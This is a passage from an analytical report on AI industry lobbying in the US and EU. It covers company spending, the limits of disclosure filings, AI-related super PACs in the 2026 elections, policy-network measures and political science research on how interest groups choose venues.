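Companies' interests explain many of the positions in the table. Nvidia sells chips, so it loses customers when Congress restricts exports. Anthropic buys computing power and competes with Chinese developers, so the same restrictions hurt its rivals. The two companies' interests don't conflict in this way on most other technology policy, but they also disagree about state laws. Nvidia's Jensen Huang said in December 2025 that state-by-state regulation would bring the industry to a halt.

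Musicians and publishers sided with Anthropic against the ban on state laws because some of those laws protect performers from digital imitation, but they often oppose it in court. Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* reports that AI companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic have faced at least 41 lawsuits from artists, publishers and others over training data. A creators' group can want strong state laws, a strict EU copyright duty and damages from Anthropic without contradicting itself.

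Interests do not predict every position. OpenAI and Anthropic sell similar products to similar customers and would both bear the cost of a state safety law, yet only Anthropic endorsed SB 53. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly over safety, and the company uses its reputation for caution to attract staff and customers. Conviction and commercial advantage both favoured endorsement, and an outsider cannot tell how much each contributed.

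The policy image of AI also changes from venue to venue. Joseph Hoefer, a lobbyist at Monument Advocacy, described AI as an export-controlled technology, an infrastructure project, a defence purchase and a liability question all at once, and said that "no single playbook covers that" (PYMNTS, *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC*, 2026). Senator Jim Banks can treat chip exports as a matter of rivalry with China and work on them with Elizabeth Warren, who distrusts large companies, although they disagree about most economic policy.

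The coalitions often cross party lines. Public First has a Democratic and a Republican leader, and Leading the Future has one super PAC for each party. Republican leaders did most of the work on overriding state laws, but the idea divided their party. *Trump's AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury* (Weigel, 2025) quotes Michael Toscano of the conservative Institute for Family Studies as saying that the interests of Trump's technology adviser were "fundamentally misaligned with the base". Religious conservatives and parents' groups had reasons to oppose the president on AI that did not apply to taxes.

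A bargain can also split a coalition based on shared interests. Child-safety and AI safety groups both opposed the 2025 ban. The 2026 proposal to trade a three-year block on state laws for online safety laws offered something to child-safety groups but little to AI safety groups.

### What the companies spent on lobbying

Anthropic spent $910,000 on federal lobbying in the second quarter of 2025, according to Axios (2025), and $2.11 million in the third quarter of 2026. Over the same period, OpenAI's quarterly spending rose from $770,000, including spending by its nonprofit arm, to $1.53 million. Nvidia spent $2.15 million in the third quarter of 2026, about $750,000 more than in the previous quarter. The 2026 figures come from Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026).

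Older technology companies still spend more on lobbying than newer ones. Google regularly spends over $3 million a quarter, and Microsoft has spent at least $2 million in every quarter since 2021, according to UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia set US lobbying spending records*. Axios reported in *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026) that Meta spent the most in the industry in the first quarter of 2026. Eleven technology companies spent $20 million that quarter, according to a count by Issue One, a group that campaigns for political reform, cited in Fortune (2026).

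PYMNTS's *AI Regulations Bring Deluge of Lobbying Efforts to DC* (2025) cites a Financial Times finding that over 500 organisations lobbied the federal government on AI in the first half of 2025, almost twice as many as two years earlier. They included opponents of the AI companies. According to Bloomberg Government, the Recording Industry Association of America paid outside lobbyists more than $1 million in 2025, and the songwriters' society ASCAP paid them more than Apple or Anthropic did.

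Lobbyists also follow decisions from one venue to another. Bloomberg Government's *K Street Shifts AI Lobbying to Where the Power Is Going* (2026) reports that, after a year of concentrating on the White House, they began to spend more of their time with legislators in March 2026, when the White House sent Congress its framework for AI legislation.

### What disclosure filings leave out

Under the Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995, lobbying firms and organisations with their own lobbyists file a quarterly report called an LD-2. The U.S. House of Representatives instructs them to name specific bills and the sections that interested them. A company that lobbies for itself also gives a good-faith estimate of its total lobbying expenses, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells. The company does not have to disclose whether it supported a bill, how much it spent on each issue or which legislators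 it met.

In their lobbying filings for the third quarter of 2025, Anthropic listed export controls and the GAIN AI Act, and Nvidia listed export control reform, according to Axios' *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025). A reader who saw only those entries could mistake the two companies for allies. Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026) rightly warns that readers also need companies' public positions, and that a reported expense is not evidence that a company changed a decision.

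Filers also report a single sum for many subjects. Hillier's *Feeling the Elephant* cites a report of $60,000 that Microsoft paid one lobbying firm in late 2024. The listed subjects included AI, cloud computing, supply chains, privacy, government surveillance, competition policy and two patent bills. Counting the whole $60,000 as AI lobbying overstates it, but dividing the sum equally among the subjects is a guess.

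Totals for "AI lobbying" have the same problem. Bloomberg Government's figure of almost $130 million for 2025 is what lobbying firms earned from clients whose filings contain any of several dozen terms, including "robotics" and "internet of things". Such broad terms inflate the figure, but it also omits lobbying by companies' own staff and all payments to advisers who do not register as lobbyists.

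Even comparisons between two companies can mislead. Nvidia reports its lobbying spending under a definition in the tax code, which also covers some lobbying of state governments and appeals to the public, while OpenAI and Anthropic use the narrower definition in the lobbying law. Press reports also contain errors. Infobae puts Nvidia's total for the first nine months of 2026 at $6.04 million. Nvidia spent about $1.4 million in the second quarter and $2.15 million in the third, so that total implies about $2.5 million in the first. But UA.News reports that Nvidia had never spent more than $2 million in a quarter before the third.

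### Super PACs and the November 2026 election

A super PAC is a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited amounts to support or oppose candidates. It must disclose its donors and cannot give money to candidates or coordinate with them. 501(c)(4) nonprofits can also spend on politics, within limits, and do not have to name their donors. *Capitol Hill Climbing* (Hillier, 2026) points out that such a nonprofit can pass money on to a super PAC, which keeps the original donor hidden. Both AI networks combine super PACs with 501(c)(4) nonprofits.

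Leading the Future began in August 2025 and raised $125 million by the end of that year, according to *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026). It copied Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC that did well in 2024 with advertisements about topics other than cryptocurrency. *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) describes the same approach for AI, with advertisements about immigration or the economy. By September 2026 Public First Action had raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic, according to *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (Scripps News). Anthropic's contributions were about seven times its federal lobbying spending in the first nine months of the year.

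| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | One national framework with lighter rules | Stricter oversight, and no federal freeze on state laws without safeguards |
| Main known donors | Andreessen Horowitz; Greg and Anna Brockman | Anthropic |
| Spending on the 2026 elections | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Congressional candidates elected | 41 of 48 | 10 of 17 |
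| Winners it backed | Jared Moskowitz (Florida) | Scott Wiener (California), Manny Rutinel (Colorado), Valerie Foushee (North Carolina) |
| Losers it backed | Darline Graham (South Carolina), Aaron Flint (Montana) | Alex Bores (New York) |

The totals come from NDTV Profit, which counted the results when two of Leading the Future's races were still undecided. They contradict Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI Action, who told reporters in October that all the money was on the side of no regulation. His claim is closer to the truth for lobbying and state elections. According to the Arizona Capitol Times (2026), Meta's super PACs had $65 million for state candidates, and Meta set up another super PAC with Google for California legislative races.

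Leading the Future's 85 percent success rate, compared with 59 percent for Public First, is weak evidence of influence. If Leading the Future's 48 candidates had an average chance of 85 percent before it spent anything, about 41 would be expected to win without its help. Many had safe seats. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that both networks largely withdrew from direct support in general elections. An Intercept analysis, relayed by HR NEWS, found that only 5 percent of their direct spending went to contested races in November.

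The exceptions went badly for Leading the Future. The group and a closely linked committee spent between $4.1 million and $4.8 million, depending on the count, backing Graham, a Republican who lost in a state that Trump had carried by 18 points. UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham* reports that several Republicans backed by Public First also lost. The national swing to the Democrats probably decided more of these races than either network did.

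Any effect of spending should be easier to detect in primaries, because few people vote and many do not know the candidates. Leading the Future's best claim to have influenced a race is the defeat of Bores, although Public First spent almost twice as much supporting him. Adam Kovacevich of the technology trade group Chamber of Progress told Fortune (2026) that it was the only race up to then in which the two networks had opposed each other. Bores also faced other opponents, so even this race does not show the effect of the money alone.

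Winning that primary also reduced the group's support. OpenAI employees protested, and Brockman dropped a planned second donation of $25 million. Ron Conway, the only Democratic donor the group had named, said he would not give again.

Candidates may still oppose the positions of a group that helped elect them. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, who was elected governor of Florida and then supported state AI rules that the group's donors oppose. Its spending may achieve more in Congress, where it mostly needs allies who will block bills. After the election, its spokesman, Jesse Hunt, reminded opponents that AI regulation "cannot pass without 60 votes in the Senate".

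### How researchers measure a policy network

A policy network consists of nodes, usually organisations or officials, and the ties between them. A tie might mean that two nodes signed the same letter, exchange information or gave money to the same campaign. The choice of tie can greatly change which nodes appear close. For example, Nvidia agreed in November 2025 to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic, so the two companies would be linked in a network based on investments but far apart in one based on positions on chip exports.

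A two-mode network has two kinds of nodes, such as actors and venues, and ties run only from one kind to the other. In the disputes above, Anthropic would have ties to Congress, the Commerce Department, the California legislature and the EU's code of practice. Nvidia would have ties to Congress and the Commerce Department, and Mistral only to the EU. Researchers can turn this into a one-mode network, called a projection, by joining any two actors that share a venue. Anthropic and Nvidia would then have a tie with a weight of two, which counts the venues they share but doesn't show that they cooperated.

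Discourse networks deal with that problem by using statements instead of venues. Researchers record who supported or rejected which claim in newspapers or hearings. *Between welcome culture and border fence* (2021), which applies the method to German reporting on refugees, defines a discourse coalition as the projection of such a network onto its actors. Projecting the network onto its claims instead shows which arguments tend to go together.

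A simple version adds one point for each position two actors share and subtracts one for each issue on which they take opposite positions. For example, it could compare two actors on three claims from the table: that federal law should block state AI laws, that the US should restrict chip sales to China, and that developers should sign the EU's code.

| Pair | Block state laws | Restrict chip sales | Sign the code | Score |
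|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and OpenAI | −1 | 0 | +1 | 0 |
| OpenAI and Meta | +1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Anthropic and Meta | −1 | 0 | −1 | −2 |
| Anthropic and Nvidia | −1 | −1 | 0 | −2 |
| Meta and Nvidia | +1 | 0 | 0 | +1 |

On these claims, OpenAI shares at least one position with both Anthropic and Meta, which share none with each other. It could therefore be a broker, an actor that connects others who have no direct tie. Analysts often measure brokerage by betweenness, the share of shortest paths between other nodes that run through a given node. Senator Marsha Blackburn was briefly a broker in June 2025, when she negotiated with Ted Cruz over exemptions that mattered to parents and musicians.

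The E–I index measures how far ties cross the line between camps. It subtracts the number of internal ties, I, from the number of external ones, E, and divides by the total:

E–I index = (E − I) / (E + I)

With 8 ties within camps and 2 between camps, the index is (2 − 8) / 10 = −0.6. The index ranges from −1, when all ties are within camps, to +1, when all ties are between camps.

The index expected by chance depends on the sizes of the camps. With two camps of five actors, 20 of the 45 possible pairs are internal and 25 are external. Random ties would give an index of about (25 − 20) / 45 = +0.11, so −0.6 would be far from chance. With one camp of nine and one of a single actor, 36 of the 45 possible pairs are internal, so random ties would give (9 − 36) / 45 = −0.6.

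### Why a central actor may have little influence

The simplest measure of an actor's centrality in a network is its number of ties. An actor can have many ties because it attends many meetings or because others want to be seen with it. On a map of participants in the EU's code of practice, organisations that could not unmute themselves in meetings would look as well connected as the developers.

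Counting a company's ties to policymakers can misjudge its influence, because a tie to President Trump counts the same as a tie to a junior congressional aide. Anthropic had ties to more venues than almost any other company in 2026, but the Pentagon still excluded it. Nvidia got permission to sell the H200 to China largely through one relationship, with Trump. Analysts can weight ties by the authority of the person at the other end, but the measure then depends on their own judgment about influence.

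Influence can also lead to a central position in a policy network, because lobbyists seek out people who already have power. A committee chair, for example, may be central because she is already influential. A single snapshot of the network cannot show whether centrality led to influence or the reverse, so researchers would need to see whether ties changed before outcomes did.

### Network research on AI policy

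Political scientists have used these methods far more on climate and energy than on AI. Tallberg and colleagues' study of the EU consultation recorded what organisations wanted, but not which of them worked together.

*GPS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for automating policy analysis, simulates a network of AI-policy actors. Language-model agents play companies, governments and regulators, and can propose joint action to one another. In one run, 47 actors made 74 proposals across 15 laws and other policy instruments. Fourteen of the proposals were reciprocated in pairs, producing seven coalitions. The agents most often approached China (seven times) and the European AI Office (six), followed by Nvidia, Microsoft and OpenAI (five each).

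Two of the simulated coalitions can be checked against what happened. The simulation paired Anthropic with California governor Gavin Newsom on SB 53, which Anthropic endorsed and Newsom signed. It also paired Anthropic with OpenAI on SB 1047, but OpenAI opposed that bill while Anthropic negotiated changes to it. The simulation therefore missed one of the most important divisions among frontier developers.

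Another experiment produced 77 coalitions among 13 actors, none of which crossed the US–China divide, giving an E–I index of −1. When the researchers told the agents to reach across it, 37 of 72 coalitions did, and the index rose to (37 − 35) / 72 = +0.03. Because a single instruction moved the network from complete separation to a nearly even mix, its shape is poor evidence of how real governments would behave. Studies of real actors would need records of meetings, joint letters and co-sponsorship, which exist but are scattered across many venues.

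### Whether large or diverse coalitions win

Klüver (2011), in *The Contextual Nature of Lobbying*, examined 2,696 interest groups and 56 policy issues in the EU. She compared what groups asked for in consultations with what the Commission then proposed, and found that groups on the larger side of an issue were more likely to succeed. Her "lobbying coalitions" include everyone who wanted the same outcome, whether or not they coordinated.

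In *When Diversity Works*, Junk (2019) studied coalitions whose members coordinated, covering 50 issues in five European countries. On issues that drew little public attention, coalitions of similar groups tended to do better, perhaps because they could agree more easily and few people noticed who else supported them. As attention grew, coalitions that united different interests gained an advantage.

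The outcome of the fight over state AI laws fits Junk's finding better than it fits a simple count of actors on each side. Five of the ten actors in the table opposed the ban and four supported it or something close to it, a much narrower split than the 99–1 vote. But the supporters were all technology companies or their investors, while the opponents included prosecutors, parents, musicians and a frontier developer. The count is also arbitrary, because the table lists some forty attorneys general as one actor.

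Chip controls drew less attention in 2025, and Nvidia defeated the GAIN AI Act with few visible allies outside the White House. Junk would predict this too, although the White House's opposition might have been enough on its own. During the drafting of the EU's code, a large and varied group of civil society organisations lost influence to a few developers in technical meetings that the public hardly followed.

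British creators ran a prominent campaign for a transparency duty, with support from musicians, publishers and members of several parties, but the government's majority in the Commons defeated it. A broad coalition helps most where a few undecided legislators can change the result, as in the US Senate, and much less where one party can outvote all the others.

A coalition's diversity can also make a proposal harder to pass, because a concession to one member may drive away another. The repeal of Section 230 in Blackburn's 2026 draft could have had this effect.

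*Lobbying Success in the United States and the European Union* (Mahoney 2007), based on interviews with 149 lobbyists about 47 issues, found that outright wins and losses were more common in Washington, while lobbyists in Brussels more often got part of what they wanted. Mistral's partial success with the AI Act and the outright defeat of the ban on state AI laws in the US Senate both fit this pattern.

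## What studies of lobbying say about choosing a venue

Most research on lobbying covers one institution at a time, so it cannot show whether a group that lost in a legislature later got what it wanted from a court or an agency. A few political scientists have followed the same issues for years, or the same groups through several venues, on subjects such as trade, stem cells and renewable energy. Similar work on AI has only recently begun.

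### Money and existing policy in Washington

Famous lobbying victories are a poor sample of lobbying, because few people write about proposals that went nowhere. To avoid this problem, Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues (2009), in *Lobbying and Policy Change*, picked organisations at random from federal lobbying reports, giving the most active ones a higher chance. They asked a lobbyist at each to name the last federal issue he or she had worked on. The 98 issues they collected between 1999 and 2002 ranged from permanent trade relations with China to payments for social workers in nursing homes. They interviewed more than 300 lobbyists and officials and followed each issue for about four years.

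The researchers identified 2,221 advocates on 214 sides, an average of 23 advocates per issue. About 40 percent of the advocates worked in government. Most committee chairs and party leaders had already taken a side and were lobbying their own colleagues, as Ted Cruz later did for the ban on state AI laws.

To see whether resources mattered, the researchers counted how often the side with more of each resource got what it wanted.

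| Resource | Issues compared | Side with more of it won |
|---|---|---|
| Allies such as committee chairs and heads of departments | 55 | 56% |
| Lobbyists who had recently left government | 40 | 55% |
| Members | 64 | 53% |
| Lobbying spending | 64 | 52% |
| Campaign contributions | 64 | 47% |
| Allies in the party leadership or the White House | 31 | 45% |

None of these results differs statistically from a coin toss. Baumgartner and colleagues argue that if money bought influence, the richer side would win at least 60 percent of the time, but their sample of 64 issues is too small to exclude that figure. Their result of 52 percent has a margin of error of about 12 points, so the true rate could be anywhere from 40 to 64 percent. The data do rule out the richer side winning four times out of five.

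One reason for the weak link is that rich groups often share a side with poor ones, and everyone on a side gets the same result. When telephone companies lobbied Congress to repeal a 3 percent tax on phone bills, they paid for the whole campaign but recruited consumer and Mexican-American groups to join it. Opponents also respond to each other. On trade with China, the House Democrats' vote-counting team worked against the agreement, while the White House and three former presidents worked for it. Existing policy may also already favour the groups that won earlier policy fights, so a rich group can spend heavily just to keep what it has.

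Existing policy was hard to change. Nothing had changed on almost seven in ten issues after two years, or on about six in ten after four. Lobbying by defenders of existing policy explains only part of this, since many proposals failed because few people in government paid attention to them. When policy did change over the four years, significant changes outnumbered modest ones by more than two to one.

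Who benefits from this inertia depends on the venue. In a state legislature that has passed no safety rules, a developer that opposes them is defending existing policy and only needs to stop a bill. After California and New York passed safety laws, developers who wanted those laws gone had to ask Congress for a change, and the laws' defenders had the easier task.

The advantage is probably smaller where one official can decide alone. In 2025, Nvidia won a change in export policy from President Trump, who did not need a majority vote to make it. Baumgartner and colleagues acknowledge that their sample may undercount issues that only agencies or courts handle, because they interviewed lobbyists who dealt mainly with Congress. Their results are therefore a better guide to the defence bill than to a licensing decision at the Commerce Department.

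### How often an issue's image changes

In theory, advocates can open up a venue by changing an issue's policy image. To see how often images change, Baumgartner and colleagues compared the arguments used on 98 issues at the time of their first interviews with those used later, typically after 18 to 24 months. A new description had become dominant on one issue and was used alongside the older arguments on three.

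The only complete change was on the telephone tax, and the campaigners had not wanted it. When the economy weakened, legislators who had been considering repeal began to think about the $5 billion a year the tax raised.

This is a reason to doubt that redescribing a proposal will win over a venue, though it may apply less to AI. Baumgartner and colleagues did not study how people first come to see a new issue, and most of the issues they studied had been in dispute for years. Arguments about frontier models are newer and may be less settled. They also looked for changes in the debate as a whole. A lobbyist who talked about China to one committee and about jobs to another could have changed votes in both without changing that debate.

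### Which groups follow an issue to a new venue

After the attempt to repeal the telephone tax failed in Congress, opponents of the tax went to court, and judges ruled that it did not apply to long-distance calls. Such persistence was common, with advocates still working on 87 of the 98 issues after the first two years. Lobbying also continues after a law passes, which the political scientist Hye Young You calls "ex post lobbying". The EU's code of practice is a good example, since companies that had failed to keep general-purpose models out of the AI Act could still lobby over what the Act's duties would mean in practice.

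To find out who makes such moves, researchers have to list the groups in every venue an issue passes through. Jourdain, Hug and Varone (2017) did this in *Lobbying Across Venues* for four policy processes in California, covering the legislature, the executive, the courts and ballot initiatives. According to Varone and colleagues, the study used a Markov transition model, which estimates a group's chance of being active at the next step from what it did and how it fared at the previous one.

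When an issue reached a new venue, groups that had lost in an earlier one were more likely to mobilise there than groups that had won. Public interest groups were more likely than business groups to keep lobbying, both in new venues and in ones they had already tried. Jourdain and colleagues conclude that having several venues offsets the advantages that some types of group have in each one.

Varone and colleagues then compared California with Switzerland on three issues both had dealt with: stem-cell research, large railway projects and renewable energy. For each of the six processes, they listed the binding decisions, including thirty for California's renewable-energy programme, and searched official records for groups that had tried to influence them.

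| | California | Switzerland |
|---|---|---|
| Groups that took part | 593 | 495 |
| Active in more than one venue | 20% | 42% |
| Active in more than two venues | 1% | 7% |
| Business groups active in more than one venue on railways | 6% | 39% |
| Citizen groups active in more than one venue on railways | 12% | 59% |

Most groups lobbied in only one venue, although groups usually say in surveys that they work in many. One exception was Pacific Gas and Electric, a California utility, which lobbied on the state's main renewable-energy laws and most of the regulator's decisions, and gave $13.9 million to defeat a ballot measure that would have raised the targets. Across the six processes, 61 percent of business groups lobbied the executive, compared with 29 percent of citizen groups. Citizen groups were more often active in the legislature.

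Varone and colleagues attribute the difference to institutions, since California's venues can reverse each other's decisions while Swiss ones mostly amend them. Measurement may explain some of the gap. A Swiss group counted as active in the legislature if it sent a written comment on a bill, which takes less effort than hiring a lobbyist in Sacramento. The researchers reply that the ballot venue has the opposite bias, because joining a Swiss campaign committee takes more effort than donating to a California one.

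By this reasoning, American AI policy resembles California's system, because a president can drop his predecessor's chip rule and a court can reject an agency's theory of preemption. EU institutions are closer to the Swiss pattern because the code of practice and the digital omnibus adjusted the AI Act without overturning it. A company that stayed out of the negotiations over the Act would have had trouble undoing the result in 2025 or 2026.

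The evidence that Varone and colleagues cite suggests that resources do little to explain why some groups lobby in several venues. In a study of 225 Danish laws, resources did not explain why some business and citizen groups lobbied both the administration and parliament. Beyers and Kerremans, who studied groups in four EU countries, found that resources explained little or nothing about who lobbied at several levels of government.

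Holyoke's work on competition between groups suggests another motive for choosing a venue. A group that stays away from a venue where its rivals are active may lose members to them, so it follows them there. Citizen groups feel this pressure most, because their supporters get little from membership except the sense that someone is fighting for the cause. One Swiss group, the Basler Appeal, called a referendum against a law on stem-cell research to gain members and money, although its leaders considered victory an "illusion". If AI advocacy groups have similar motives, the venues they choose are an unreliable guide to where they expect to win.

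### Compensation or persistence

Groups that lose in one venue tend to try another, as the compensation hypothesis predicts. Besides the California result, Varone and colleagues found the same tendency in their six processes after controlling for the country, the issue and the type of group. This finding rests on only about 130 losing groups, because 84 percent of the 821 groups whose first result the researchers could judge had got what they wanted.

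There is less evidence on whether groups win in a second venue than on whether they enter one, and more of it favours the persistence hypothesis, that groups strong in one venue are strong in the others. Later research on the same three issues in California and Switzerland found that extra venues gave citizen groups more chances to take part, but business groups still reached their goals more often, even after allowing for whether each group had used one venue or several.

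Good connections do not guarantee success either. *Defending the status quo across venues and coalitions* (Varone, Ingold and Jourdain, 2016) mapped the ties among 152 groups that tried to influence California's stem-cell policy. Very few of them both worked in several venues and belonged to several coalitions. For groups defending existing policy, a central position in the network was not enough to improve their results.

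Both hypotheses can be right, because they apply best to different groups. A poor group may enter a second venue because it lost in the first, while a rich group may do so because it can win there too. But rich groups also try a second venue after losing, as the telephone companies' side did.

Larger datasets would not easily settle the question. The political scientists Gause and Lorenz point out that groups may need to lobby different federal venues at different times and on different issues. Lobbying disclosures can reveal some of these shifts, and they cover far more groups than anyone could interview. But groups do not have to disclose what they wanted, so researchers cannot tell from the filings alone whether a group is trying again after a loss or protecting a gain.

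### Success, influence and the choice of venue

All these researchers measure success by comparing what a group wanted with what happened. This is not the same as influence, which is the difference the group made. A small company that signs a letter scores as well as the trade association that drafted the winning amendment, because both wanted the same result. A losing campaign can also have influence. Beeban Kidron's supporters would count as having failed because they did not get their transparency duty into the UK's data bill, but the government agreed to publish its report on AI and copyright three months earlier than planned.

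Comparing success rates between venues is harder still, because groups go where they expect to win. Suppose that groups with a strong case win 60 percent of the time and groups with a weak case win 20 percent of the time, whichever venue they use. If 80 of the 100 groups that go to court have a strong case, but only 20 of the 100 that go to the legislature do, the success rates will be 52 percent in court and 28 percent in the legislature. The court looks almost twice as favourable, although the choice of venue did not affect any group's chance of winning.

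This selection may also help explain why 84 percent of the groups in the six processes won at their first attempt. Some may have stayed out until they saw a good chance, or joined a side that was already winning. Baumgartner and colleagues similarly find that groups spend more when a proposal seems likely to pass or when their opponents are spending, so spending is partly a response to the contest.

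Proposals that somebody blocked early are the hardest to study. Varone and colleagues began with binding decisions, so a proposal that never reached one would not appear in their data. Baumgartner and colleagues could pick up more of these proposals because the lobbyists in their study could name any issue, however obscure, but somebody still had to be working on it. The language that Republican leaders wanted to add to the 2025 defence bill was never public, and if reporters had not learned of the attempt, researchers would have had almost nothing to study.

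A study's findings also depend on which issues it examines. Hug and Jourdain's *Explaining Policy Bandwagons with Markov Models* cites earlier research by Baumgartner and Leech on 137 federal issues. The busiest 5 percent attracted more than 45 percent of all lobbying, while the quieter half attracted no more than 3 percent. Hug and Jourdain chose five California processes that were obviously crowded. Results from crowded issues may carry over to the fight over state AI laws, but they are a weaker guide to the technical workshops where developers discussed the EU's code.

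Baumgartner and colleagues also finished their interviews before super PACs existed, so their figures on campaign contributions cannot show what a $125 million fund like Leading the Future's can do. The issues they studied came from almost every area of federal policy, so the results are averages that may not hold for a field with only a few large developers.

### What research on AI lobbying can show

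Researchers who study AI lobbying directly have mostly looked for signs of capture, in which officials come to serve the industry they are supposed to regulate. In 2026 one team collected 249 instances from news coverage of the EU AI Act and the international AI summits, and sorted them into 27 mechanisms. The catalogue helps people recognise tactics and notice when a company uses the same one in Brussels and at a summit. It can't measure how often the tactics work, because journalists report lobbying that seems scandalous or successful and rarely report requests that officials ignored. The count also depends on what reporters could find out, so it may understate capture in venues that are harder to report on.

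Wei and co-authors interviewed experts on AI policy for a 2024 study of how companies influence it. Interviews can uncover influence that leaves no documents, such as an informal conversation before anyone has drafted a bill. But an expert's opinion that a company shaped a rule does not establish that the rule would otherwise have been different. Experts also read the same news and talk to one another, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it seems.

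Other researchers in 2026 studied public comments and Senate hearings. Comments record what each organisation asked for in its own words and on a known date, so researchers can compare them with the final text. A match may still be a coincidence, or the official may have held the view already. Companies can also be more cooperative in public than in private. Hearings show whom senators choose to listen to. The chair's staff invite most of the witnesses, often because they know what those witnesses will say, so a company's frequent appearances may result from its standing with the committee rather than cause it.

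None of these methods follows a group from one venue to the next. For instance, they can show how a company behaved in the negotiations over the AI Act, but not whether a defeat there led it to ask the US government for help.

### A study that would do better

A better study would sample proposals instead of laws. Researchers could follow Baumgartner and colleagues by asking lobbyists at developers, advocacy groups and trade associations which AI proposal they had worked on most recently. Asking officials which ideas they had considered and dropped would add some proposals that were abandoned early. The sample should include riders, export rules and contract terms as well as AI bills, because a study confined to AI-specific venues would miss much of what binds developers.

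For each proposal, the researchers would record what every group wanted, clause by clause, before the decision, then follow each clause through every draft and venue. Where a change matched a group's request, they would look for the officials' reasons in internal documents and in interviews with people on several sides. The investigation of the EU's code lacked this last step. A draft had changed as Google and Microsoft had asked, but there was no record of why.

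To measure the effect of a venue, researchers need cases in which the groups did not choose the venue. Varone, Ingold and Jourdain point out that some moves between venues are built into the process, as when a legislature leaves the details of a law to an agency. The AI Act, for example, left the details of Article 55 to a code of practice. Researchers could compare how the groups that lost in 2023 later fared on the disputed clauses that moved to the code and on those that stayed with the legislators.

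As an invented example, suppose these groups started with 20 percent of what they wanted on both kinds of clause, and two years later had 35 percent on the clauses that moved and 25 percent on the clauses that stayed. The gains are 15 points and 5 points, so the estimated effect of the new venue is 10 points. This method, called difference-in-differences, assumes that without the move the groups would have gained equally on both kinds of clause. That may be false here, because negotiators tend to postpone the questions they find hardest to settle, and those might have changed more anyway.

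The small number of cases is a bigger obstacle. Researchers would need about 190 independent contests to have an 80 percent chance of distinguishing a side that wins 60 percent of the time from one that wins half. Frontier AI policy has produced far fewer, and the clauses of a single bill are not independent because negotiators trade them against each other. Researchers could add disputes over data protection, online platforms and other technology, where many of the same companies lobby. That would give them enough cases to detect a modest effect, but they would then have to show that findings about cookie rules, for example, also apply to rules for frontier models.
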